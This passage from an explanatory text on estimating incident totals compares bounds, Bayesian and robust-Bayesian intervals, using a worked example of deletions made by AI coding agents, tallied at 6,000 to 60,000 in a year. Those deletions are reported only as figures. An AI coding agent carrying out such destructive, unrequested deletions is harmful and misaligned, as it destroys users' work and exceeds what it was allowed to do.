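Supporters of bounds argue that people who disagree about a prior can still agree on a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises "incredible certitude", meaning exact findings that rest on unsupported assumptions. Manski argues that scientists who want the public to trust their findings should be honest about what they don't know. Trying several priors may not solve the problem. Manski and Molinari object that sensitivity analyses often compare several strong assumptions, none of which is realistic.

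When even the bounds are too wide, an analyst can decline to give an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues do so if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts cannot agree on a range. A capture rate between 2% and 20% would be narrow enough, but one between 0.1% and 20% would not. Their "unclassifiable" category includes such cases.

Greenland argues for using a prior. A sharp range may exclude the truth, and widening it to be safe may make it too vague to use. Either way, the range ignores differences in plausibility. Few people who accept a capture of 20% would call 21% impossible. Someone deciding whether to act may also need a probability. If a regulator would intervene above 10,000 deletions, the bounds only show that the total could be on either side of that threshold. The model above gives an 86% chance that the total is higher, but a uniform prior on capture between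 2% and 20% gives 56%. Manski wants to avoid this kind of disagreement.

*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) compared the two approaches on simulated surveys of 500 people, which were used to estimate how common a trait was. Some people did not answer, and the bias was the difference in the log-odds of the trait between them and the people who did. Both approaches assumed that this difference lay between −2 and 2, and the Bayesian one put a uniform prior on that range. The table shows how often each approach's nominal 95% interval contained the true prevalence.

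| True bias | Ignoring the bias | Bounds | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −2 to 2 | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Anywhere from −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| **Average length of interval** | **0.11** | **0.33** | **0.28** |

The Bayesian interval was shorter and achieved its stated coverage when the prior was right. The bounds were more reliable when the bias was at the edge of the assumed range, and sometimes when it was beyond it. Gustafson and Greenland do not say which of these two intervals is better, though they recommend Bayesian intervals in general because simulations can test them. For AI incidents, the assumed range of capture is often little more than a guess, so it seems reasonable to accept the longer bounds.

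*Robust Bayesian* methods offer a compromise. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a version that uses one prior for what the data can determine and, for the rest, every prior consistent with the assumptions. In the coding example, some of these priors put nearly all their weight near 20% capture and others near 2%, so the posterior medians range from 6,000 to 60,000, matching the bounds. Comparing this range with the single-prior result shows how much precision came from choosing one prior. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), such comparisons have shown that the prior supplied much of the apparent information in some economic models.

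Dominitz and Manski now also think a strict line between possible and impossible is too rigid. They propose giving each possibility a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so an analyst could give a capture of 25% a low degree without lowering any other. It is still unclear whether decision-makers will find this useful.

### What to report

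An analyst can publish the bounds and the posterior together if readers can see where each number came from. The table below does this for the coding agents. Its bounds don't include chance variation, which would widen them at each end by about 6% for the total and 10% for growth.

| Quantity | Result | What the data determined | What the analyst assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count relative to B's | 4 times (95% interval 3.5 to 4.5) | The ratio and its interval | Both databases use the same definition |
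| A's capture probability | 2% to 20% | Nothing | The whole range |
| Deletions in the second year, bounds | 6,000 to 60,000 | A's count of 1,200 | Capture of 2% to 20%; every entry is a separate, real deletion |
| Deletions in the second year, posterior | 19,000 (95% interval 6,000 to 60,000) | A's count of 1,200 | A normal prior on log capture, centred on 6.3% |
| Deletions per million sessions | 60 to 600 | A's count and 100 million sessions | Capture of 2% to 20%; accurate session figures |
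| Growth in deletions | 1.33 to 2.86 times | A's count doubled | Capture changed by a factor of 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Change in deletions per session | 0.53 to 1.14 times | A's count doubled and sessions grew 2.5-fold | The same limits on capture; accurate session figures |
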